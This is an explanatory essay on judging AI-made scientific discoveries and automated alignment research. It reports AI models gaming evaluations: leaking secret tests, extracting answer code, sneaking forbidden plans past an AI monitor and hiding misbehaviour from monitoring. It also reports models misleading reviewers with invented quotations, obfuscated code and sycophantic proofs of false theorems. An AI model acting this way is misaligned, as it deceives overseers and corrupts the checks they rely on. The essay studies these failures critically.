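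Gary Peltz of Stanford also tested some of the co-scientist's proposals in new experiments. He asked it for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a kind of scarring, and tried its suggestions on small clusters of human liver cells. Drugs aimed at two of its three suggested targets reduced the scarring, but drugs aimed at the two targets Peltz had picked himself did not. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis. Peltz's results and O'Reilly's objection may both be right, because an experiment can confirm that a drug works without showing that the idea was new.

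### Predicting the past

Researchers can avoid the wait by giving a model only older texts and checking its predictions against what scientists did next. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory trained small language models on summaries of materials research up to various past years. They used the models to predict which materials would turn out to be thermoelectric, or able to turn heat into electricity. Among materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics, one in the top 50 predictions was on average eight times as likely as a random one to be studied for this purpose within five years.

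This result is about what scientists studied, not what is true. A model that predicted which topics would become popular in materials research would do well on the test, and a correct prediction that nobody tested would count as a miss. This is a serious weakness for frontier questions, because the most valuable predictions may be those that scientists were least inclined to follow up.

Leaks are also harder to prevent with large models. Training one from scratch for every past year would cost far too much, so testers normally use an existing model and rely on its stated cutoff date. But preprints and conference talks often appear months before official publication, developers may add newer text in later stages of training, and a web search can return an old page that somebody has since updated. Hindsight also biases the questions, because someone writing about last year's discoveries will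 mostly choose ideas that worked. A model that predicts success every time then gets a good score.

Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues dealt with this last problem in 2024 by showing models pairs of neuroscience abstracts. One abstract in each pair was real, and the other had an altered result. The models picked the real one 81% of the time, compared with 63% for human experts. This is impressive, but guessing would get 50%, and a frontier question doesn't come with two answers, one of which is right.

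### Forecasts that nobody can look up

When a forecast is about something that hasn't happened yet, its answer is the hardest kind to leak, but the forecast can take a very long time to score. In 1705 Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did, nearly 17 years after his death.

One common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance gets a penalty of 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, then

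average penalty = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term of the last expression, and that term is smallest when p equals q. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens the forecaster's average score.

Forecasts are most useful for checking an AI's theory when the theory predicts something that rival theories don't. A good overall forecasting record is weaker evidence. Suppose 90% of new drugs for some disease fail. A system that gives every drug a 10% chance of success will have an average squared error of 0.09, far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, even though it uses no information about any particular drug. Testers should therefore compare a system's score with the score from always predicting the usual success rate.

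Some models do much better than that on familiar kinds of experiment. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the effects in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. For experiments unpublished when its training data ended, the correlation was 0.90, so memory can't explain the result. Predictions this good could help researchers choose which experiments to run. But a language model's training data includes a great deal about how Americans respond to surveys, and it may not include as much about an unexplained disease.

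### When the experiment needs checking too

Somebody also has to interpret an experiment's results, and can get this wrong. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley, mixed and heated powders to make materials that computer models had predicted. It then fired X-rays at each product, and software decided from the resulting pattern of peaks whether it was the intended material. In November 2023 its developers reported that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted, in 17 days.

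Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined the products in 2024 and concluded that none was a new material. The most common problem was disorder. In the predicted materials, each element has its own positions in a repeating pattern, but in many real materials two elements share the same positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions have the same chemical formula and very similar X-ray patterns, although the ordered one should produce some extra weak peaks. The critics thought the A-Lab had probably made a disordered material that chemists already knew in about two thirds of the claimed successes.

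A correction to the A-Lab's paper conceded much less. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the correction classed four of the 40 reported successes as inconclusive and described the materials as new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The two verdicts differ partly because the critics asked whether anything was new, and a robot can make exactly the intended material without adding anything to chemistry. The furnaces and the X-ray machine worked, but the automated interpretation was wrong, since software that looks for a predicted pattern in messy data is quite likely to find it.

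The sociologist Harry Collins described a deeper version of this problem. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that large aluminium bars had picked up gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. To know whose detector worked, physicists needed to know whether waves of that strength were reaching the Earth, but they needed a working detector to find that out. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

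The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists had sensible ways to resolve the problem. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their own detectors and picked them up, and they also found a programming error in his analysis. Weber objected that real waves might not resemble the pulses, which was possible, but by then his claim had become very hard to believe. The physicists who later did detect gravitational waves went further by having a few colleagues secretly add fake signals to the data. In 2010 the teams analysed one of these signals for months before learning it was fake.

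The regress matters for AI proposals because a failed experiment can mean either that the idea was wrong or that somebody did the experiment badly. Suppose a test detects a real effect 60% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. A negative result then occurs 40% of the time if the idea is right and 95% of the time if it is wrong, so someone who gave the idea a 50% chance before the test should still give it about 30% after a negative result. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends counting a negative result as valid only if the preparation was sound and the instrument could have detected the effect. It also recommends listing botched and unclear runs separately but including them in the total number of attempts, so that nobody can leave an unwelcome failure out of the record.

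### What Kosmos got right

Many AI discoveries so far come from reanalysing data that somebody had already collected. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a system from the company Edison Scientific that takes a dataset and a research question, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code. On average, it reads 1,500 papers and runs 42,000 lines of code. To measure its accuracy, they took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to reproduce each one or look for support in the literature, without seeing Kosmos's own code or citations. The published percentages imply these counts:

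| Type of statement | Rated | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Kosmos's synthesis statements interpreted its results, and an interpretation is usually what people want when they ask a frontier question. Only 19 of these statements were rated, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important, and they say it makes excessively strong claims.

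Each discovery that Kosmos describes rests on about 25 claims, so at 79.4% accuracy we should expect about five of them to be wrong. Not all of these errors will matter, but an expert has to work out which ones do, and Mitchener and colleagues say there is no reliable automated way to do this.

"Accurate" also has a limited meaning here. In one run, Kosmos analyzed measurements from 17 mice in an unpublished study, which found that cooling protected the brain from injury. Kosmos identified the same group of chemical changes as the researchers, and its estimates for the 15 most affected chemicals matched theirs almost perfectly. But both analyses used the same data, so if the mice were unusual or the measurements were inaccurate, Kosmos and the researchers would have agreed on a wrong answer.

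The most novel of Kosmos's seven published discoveries had a better test. Kosmos proposed that certain brain cells become vulnerable with age because they lose proteins called flippases, which normally keep an "eat me" signal off the cell's surface. Mitchener and colleagues found the same pattern in another research group's data, although the changes were smaller. They also saw a similar trend in tissue from people with Alzheimer's disease. The idea could have failed either test, so both results count in its favour. Neither shows that losing flippases causes the damage, because some other age-related change in the brain could explain both. To test whether it does, researchers would have to restore the proteins in ageing mice and see whether more cells survive.

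### An enzyme and a doctoral thesis

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a system of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search through 1.9 billion clusters of proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents spent 21 hours gathering more than 200,000 of these enzymes, selecting 3,500 candidates and writing reports on the best 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, beside the gene for one enzyme. The repeats look rather like those in CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

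Anyone can easily check that the repeats exist, because the DNA is public. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) traces it to a virus from American pig farms whose genome biologists published in 2021. Those biologists had identified the enzyme but, according to Anthropic's preprint, not the repeats. Yoon and colleagues also found that the repeats appear as separate RNA molecules during an infection, so the repeats probably have a function.

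Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) calls the system's function unknown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the geneticist Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results "very interesting" but preliminary, and said they did not demonstrate gene editing. Biologists will need experiments to find the function, for example by deleting the repeats and seeing what the virus can no longer do.

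The dispute is about whether the finding was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. The group used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found on its own. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a paper on the enzymes to Claude.

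Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre doesn't accuse the company of taking his work and says he can't show that it did. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* also found no established evidence that the company took his work.

Who saw the repeats first makes little difference to the biology, but it affects how much to expect of Claude's next discovery. If Claude found the repeats unaided, it succeeded on a question with no published answer. If the drafts somehow reached Claude, the case is more like that of GPT-5, which found solutions to "unsolved" Erdős problems in the literature.

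A follow-up test makes the first possibility more plausible. Infobae reports that Anthropic gave the same DNA to seven of its models. When the DNA was part of the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When it was in files that they could examine with analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%. In many of the failed attempts, that model never read a long enough stretch to see more than one repeat. So some models can evidently spot the pattern just by reading the sequence. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar repeats beside another family of enzymes. They had used a model trained only on DNA, which couldn't have learned about the repeats from a dissertation. Neither result rules out a leak, but both suggest that Claude could have found the repeats without one.

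### How many proposals survive?

The enzyme was one of 20 candidates that the agents wrote up from a pool of 3,500. A single success gives little idea of how often such proposals work. To find out, somebody has to test a whole batch and report the failures too.

Anthropic did this for a simpler kind of task. Its *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how Claude designed small proteins meant to stick to particular target proteins, as many medicines do. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested all 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 (about 27%) stuck, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic says is typical.

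Claude also succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets, but this is less informative than the 27% because it had at least 30 attempts at each target. Even a designer whose designs work only 5% of the time would have about a 79% chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts. Success rates for individual targets ranged from 90% to zero, with no confirmed successes among the 90 designs for a large bacterial protein called MBP. Anthropic dropped a sixteenth target because the protein clumped together and stuck to everything, which made the results meaningless. That is a fair reason to leave it out, and Anthropic disclosed it, but a less careful company could drop its failures in the same way.

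Most of the targets are standard ones that protein designers have studied for years, and Claude had access to the published work on them. The laboratory results still settle whether each design sticks to its target, since nobody could have looked that up for a new protein. Finding out whether any design would make a good drug would take years of further tests.

Most scientific hypotheses cost far more to test than these proteins, so researchers often ask experts to rate them instead. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated hypotheses related to their own papers for novelty, feasibility and how likely they were to be true. Some of the hypotheses were extracted from the papers and others were proposed by AI. Only 1.4% of the scientists said that the hypotheses attributed to their papers were made up. Few people are better placed to judge these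 hypotheses, but their ratings of untested ones are still forecasts.

Such forecasts may make AI look better than it is. In 2025 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned research idea about language models, which came from either an AI system or a human expert. Before the work began, reviewers rated the AI's ideas more highly. After seeing the results, they lowered their ratings of the AI's ideas much more than those of the human ideas, and the AI's lead disappeared. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the AI's ideas looked better before they were tried than they turned out to be, though the AI systems of 2026 may choose better ideas.

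### Does selective reporting explain the record?

Suppose an AI system proposes 200 hypotheses, all of them wrong, and a laboratory tests every one with a false positive rate of 5%. About ten will appear to succeed. If the company announces only those ten, the system will look inventive. Testing the ten again with new samples would expose the problem, since on average only 0.5 of them would pass a second time. The best of many results is usually partly lucky, and reanalyzing the same data doesn't remove the luck, so *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* insists on fresh evidence for any finding that researchers picked out because it did well.

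Selective reporting probably explains much of why AI's record in laboratory science looks so impressive. Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries and mention that earlier runs for some of them led in different directions, but don't show those results. They also say that repeated runs may not reach the same discovery. Google's phage question was a single case, chosen by people who knew the answer. Nobody can calculate a success rate from these reports, though none of this is dishonest.

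It doesn't explain everything, though. The protein designs are the clearest exception, because Anthropic reported the total number tested. CASP is another, because its organisers choose the proteins and score every entry.

Medicine had the same problem and partly solved it by making researchers register trials in advance. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large American trials of ways to prevent or treat heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. After researchers had to declare their main outcome before starting, only 2 of 25 did. Much of the earlier success probably came from researchers choosing, after seeing the results, which outcome to emphasise, since treatments are unlikely to have become that much worse within a few years. Part of the drop may also be because ordinary care had improved and was harder to beat.

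### A test registered in advance

A registered test of AI hypotheses could work much the same way. Most of its parts already exist in medicine, in CASP or in the detection of gravitational waves:

1. The testers fix the version of the model and ask it for a set number of hypotheses about questions with no published answer. They store every hypothesis, with the model's stated confidence, where nobody can edit it.
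2. They collect hypotheses from human specialists on the same questions and add some decoys that are known to be false.
3. They search the literature and ask specialists whether anybody has already found the answer, including in unpublished work.
4. They publish the experiment, the result that would count as success and the result that would count as failure for each hypothesis.
5. Laboratory staff run the experiments without knowing which hypotheses came from AI, and include samples with a known effect to show that the equipment works.
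6. The testers report every attempt, including the failed and unclear ones, and repeat each success with fresh samples.

*Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) proposes several of these safeguards for its own planned test of AI-generated hypotheses. It also proposes that testers question the model after each run to check whether it already had information about the target. This would catch some leaks, but not what Feng and colleagues called "subconscious plagiarism". The paper also recommends that testers report what share of the generated hypotheses they verified but never train a model to improve that share, because a model could raise it by proposing only safe and obvious ideas.

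Few laboratories could afford to test everything. If a system proposes 400 hypotheses and there is money for 40 experiments, it would be better to test the system's top 20 and a random 20 of the rest than to test its top 40. Testing only the top 40 would teach nobody anything about the other 360, or about whether the ranking was any good. If the random ones did just as well as the top 20, people should stop relying on the ranking. Even if all 40 were chosen at random, the results would be rough. If 12 of them survived, the success rate for the whole set could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%.

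The choice of questions would also be biased towards those that laboratories can test quickly. A company can find out within weeks whether a protein sticks to its target. A hypothesis about why a disease takes 20 years to develop might need a study that lasts just as long. The study could still establish whether the hypothesis was right, but by then nobody would be using the model that proposed it, so the result would come too late to help anyone decide whether to trust that model.

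## What if human approval is the only check?

Some questions can't be settled by any study, proof or experiment, however long people wait. A government might ask an AI system how to prepare for a technology that could arrive in 2060. The government can carry out only one plan, and if things go well, nobody can rerun history to find out whether the plan helped. Or a philosopher might ask an AI system for the right definition of consciousness. She can't settle that by measuring anything, because she would need a definition to know what to measure. In cases like these, people can only read the answer, think about it, and approve or reject it.

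Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, call work of this kind "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they reliably recognise buses in photographs, though nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like a bus. A fuzzy task becomes hard to supervise when people's judgement about it is also systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted the ether without good evidence for it. Physicists corrected this mistake because they kept testing ideas that depended on the ether until the results didn't fit. Bowkis and colleagues think this process works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. It presumably works even less well in a field with no experiments.

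Ethics is an unusual case because philosophers disagree about whether approval is only evidence that a moral answer is right or part of what makes it right. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means roughly that a fully informed and impartial "ideal observer" would approve of it. On this view, a real person's approval counts only to the extent that the person resembles this observer, and a tired, rushed reviewer doesn't resemble it much. Other philosophers think moral truths don't depend on anyone's reactions. If so, people could approve of a wrong answer. Both sides have reason to worry about an AI system that has learned to win the approval of the particular reviewers it had in training.

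People can run a simple test of whether their approval is evidence that a conclusion is true. They ask the system for the best case for the conclusion and, in a new conversation, the best case against it, then show each case to a different group of reviewers. If both groups approve equally often, their approval is evidence of the system's skill at arguing but not of whether the conclusion is true.

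### How training on approval goes wrong

Developers have trained chatbots on approval for years, with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually has three steps:

1. People rate the model's answers, or pick the better of two.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings, because people are too slow and expensive to rate every answer.
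3. The main model answers a great many questions, the reward model scores each answer, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

When human approval is the only check, the truth of an answer affects training only if it affects what reviewers think of the answer. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to hard questions, of which 20 are right, 20 are wrong but convincing, and 60 are wrong in ways that reviewers notice. The reviewers approve the first two groups. Training then makes both kinds of answer more likely, since they earned the same reward, and gradually removes the obvious mistakes. If it strengthens both kinds equally, the model will end up giving 50 right answers and 50 convincing wrong ones out of every 100.

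The model has improved from 20% right to 50%, but the check has stopped working. Before training, reviewers accepted 20 of the 80 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 25%. Now they accept all 50 wrong answers, a rate of 100%, so their approval no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The reviewers can't see this. Their overall approval rate has risen from 40% to 100%, which looks like a great success.

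The outcome can be worse than 50 right answers out of 100. If a question is too hard, the model may never produce a right answer, and training can then reinforce only the convincing wrong ones. Frontier questions are the most likely to be this hard. This can happen without the model intending anything, as with the human simulator in the latent-knowledge argument.

### A trial with real reviewers

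Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. They used two tasks with answer keys so that they could count the reviewers' mistakes. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a short program to solve a problem. To review the reading answers, they hired 35 people experienced in close reading, who had three minutes per answer. To review the programs, they hired ten students who knew Python, who had ten minutes per program. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions per task from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had written them.

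| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted approval of arguments in the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of right answers barely changed. Even if the reviewers in the first row had accepted every right answer, their acceptance would have multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 2.4 (1/0.410) before training and about 1.5 afterwards.

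In the reading task, the trained models misled people by making up statistics and quotations that sounded relevant. They also argued consistently, whereas the untrained model had sometimes argued for one answer and then the other. In the programming task, the trained models wrote code so hard to follow that the students had to rely on running a few tests of their own. One such program passed every test its reviewer thought of but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but reviewers could more easily see that it was wrong because the code was clear.

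The reviewers had not become lazier. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the real answer key instead of approval. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often, which is good evidence that rewarding approval caused the problem.

The size of the effect is harder to apply to current systems. The models had only about seven billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards. Readers had three minutes to judge arguments about passages of about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read, so they couldn't check an argument against the whole text. A careful reader with an afternoon would have done better. The programming reward was also rather artificial. Wen and colleagues had noticed that students mostly wrote two or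 three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, and it learned to pass them. But a specialist judging a frontier answer may well be in the same position as the hurried readers, since nobody has time to check everything the answer depends on.

### Proofs of false theorems

More recent tests look at sycophancy, a model's related habit of going along with a user's mistake. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) collected problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had a language model alter each one to require a proof of something false. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and polished the results, leaving 504 problems. In one, the original task was to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. The altered task was to prove that all its roots are real.

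A good answer would say the statement is false, or at least prove the correct version instead. GPT-5 did best of ten models but still produced a "proof" of the false statement 29% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time. A language model sorted the responses, and it agreed with human markers on 95% of a sample, so these figures are probably about right.

The models were more likely to go along with a false statement when the mathematics was too hard for them. On problems that called for a full proof, GPT-5 "proved" 21.5% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it couldn't. Most of the models also did worse when Petrov and colleagues presented the false theorem as the model's own idea. That is a bad sign for research in which an AI system proposes an idea and then spends a week building on it.

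Approval training may be part of the cause, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The models may also assume a statement is true because they were asked to prove it, as a student in an exam would. When Petrov and colleagues told the models to check each statement before trying to prove it, DeepSeek-V3.1's sycophancy rate fell by about 34 percentage points. Much of its sycophancy therefore came from this assumption, which a better prompt can reduce. No remedy they tried removed sycophancy completely. When a model wrote four responses and then selected one as the best, it often chose a confident false proof over a response that had identified the mistake.

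The problem has persisted as models have improved. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from a group at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. But the same group collected 87 false statements based on new research papers and concluded that models still "frequently claim to prove false statements". In mathematics, users can protect themselves by asking for the proof in Lean, which a computer can check. Someone who asks a model to defend a mistaken political strategy has no such check and may get a confident defence of it.

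### When a model games the score

Developers can avoid some of these problems by replacing reviewers with an automatic test, but then a model may exploit the test. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating:

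| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests it would later have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

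If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, but if it counts cheating as success, it credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR says none of the three figures is a robust measure of the model's ability. It used other evidence to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

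The model's cheating doesn't show that it would fool a human reviewer. But METR had written rules, secret tests and records of everything the model did, and still couldn't say whether the answer was 11 hours or 270. Someone reviewing an essay on long-range strategy has much less to go on. Cheating in such an essay would mean relying on the reader's prejudices to make the argument, which no rule forbids.

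### Can AI do the research that makes AI safe?

These problems matter most in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. AI companies hope to have AI do much of this work because they expect future systems to be more capable than the people who supervise them. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, whose subtitle gives his verdict: "we have a real shot; there are a lot of ways we can fail".

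Carlsmith sets a fairly modest target, an AI system that does alignment research about as well as the best human experts. People could miss this target because they can't tell good research from bad, or because they run out of time or money. A system might also withhold effort or deliberately mislead people. Carlsmith thinks evaluating the research is a particular difficulty, much more so for some kinds of alignment research than for others. People can repeat the experiments in empirical research, but they mostly have to judge conceptual research by reading its arguments, for example about whether a system that behaves well in tests would still behave well if it could easily escape human control.

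He proposes automating the empirical part first. AI systems could then run a huge number of experiments on better ways to test, train and monitor other AI systems. With those better methods, people might be able to trust AI with some of the conceptual work too. Scientists improved the thermometer in much the same way.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong argued that research on making AI more capable has an advantage over alignment research that may be impossible to remove. Companies can ultimately judge capabilities research by an objective measure, such as revenue, and try again if it fails, but they have to rely on fallible human judgement to evaluate alignment and may not get a second try. If this is right, automation could speed up the dangerous research more than the research meant to make AI safe.

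Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more worried than Carlsmith about plausible but wrong work. They assume for the sake of argument that no AI researcher is trying to sabotage anything, and argue that automated alignment could still end with people confidently releasing a dangerous system. Human researchers make mistakes too, of course. But Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find, for several reasons:

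- Training on approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers don't look.
- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't. An AI researcher might name a file in a way that reveals to the tested model that it is being tested, and a reviewer might not think to check.
- Copies of one model share their blind spots, so many papers can be wrong in the same way.
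- AI systems can produce far more research than people have time to read carefully.
- Some arguments may depend on ideas that no person can follow.

Papers with no mistakes in their calculations can still add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten AI-written papers would each triple the odds that the next system is safe. If they were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and somebody who started at even odds would put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000. But all ten may rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers are worthless if it is, then there is a 10% chance that the odds are still even. That puts the chance that the system is unsafe at about 5%, nearly 3,000 times as high. According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate and similar methods don't solve this yet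 because they have no good way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on each other.

In most fields, people would eventually find such an error because something stopped working. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't count on this, since the first sign of trouble may be a dangerous system already released. This seems too pessimistic about present systems, which misbehave in ways that people notice and survive. OpenAI's monitoring caught GPT-5.6 Sol hiding its own misbehaviour, and METR found it reassuring that such incidents had come to light. But METR said it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could then mean either that the training had worked or that the monitoring had stopped working.

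### Automated research with a score to improve

Anthropic has tested the part of alignment research that Carlsmith wanted to automate first. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner picked ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy and hiding uncertainty. For each one, they had five copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on a small open model that had the problem. Each agent read the literature, wrote a training program, trained the small model for about half an hour, and received a score. It kept trying for up to 48 hours, and the agents shared results with each other.

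The score combined three to five tests of the same bad behaviour. On each test, Chen and colleagues measured how far the new training closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which made it hard for a method to score well by improving on one test and neglecting the others. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests scored 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%.

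The agents improved the score for all ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each one, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements mostly carried over to conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour. The methods also worked on larger models. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the 28 human researchers, all experienced in the subject, had much less opportunity, because each could spend up to eight hours on an idea but could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

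Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent trained the same model again to try to get a higher score by luck. In a few, it tried to get a forbidden plan past the AI monitor that approved its code. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these 39 attempts.

They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities, but this check could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods lowered the model's score for following instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. One would expect this from a search with no penalty for damage too small to fail the check. It is a minor flaw in an impressive result, but it shows that pursuing even a measured goal can cause damage just too small for the checks to catch.

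*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reported success, with AI agents outperforming human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. In both studies, the agents had a numerical score to improve. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to judge.

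### Automated research without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on that more open-ended kind of research. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers, which two groups had written for a major AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model behind it, and additional computing power for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and researchers from the original teams then reviewed the paper.

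The agents did all the engineering without help, reading the literature, repairing broken software and running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were sensible and close to their own early ones. The agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them within hours, and never went back. One agent tried several ways of detecting unusual data and, when they failed, wrote a paper arguing that no such method existed. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original study, called this "a huge leap".

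Both agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and their own reviewer never accepted one. Its criticisms covered much of what the human experts later said, but the serious ones were mixed with many trivial ones. The agents responded by adding qualifications and weakening their claims, but they needed to design a better experiment. They finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same way, although that model spent the whole $3,000 budget in about two days.

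This result warrants caution because it covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the question in their own way, which may have made them less open to another approach. Kirgis and colleagues say that some reviewers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the rejections were not close, and Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and most of the records so that others can check their interpretation.

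The agents' papers don't fit Bowkis and colleagues' fears very well, because they were wrong or empty but not convincing. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to game the review, even though the agents knew how reviewers would score them. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and reported negative results. This is an encouraging sign about the honesty of present systems, at least in this setting.

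This case is less encouraging about human approval as a check, because the reviewers had spent months on the question they were judging and had their own answer to compare with the agent's. Nobody has those advantages on a frontier question. Ordinary conference reviewers are much less reliable. When the same conference had two committees judge the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. One of the AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts of the agents' papers, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

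### From measurable goals to unmeasurable ones

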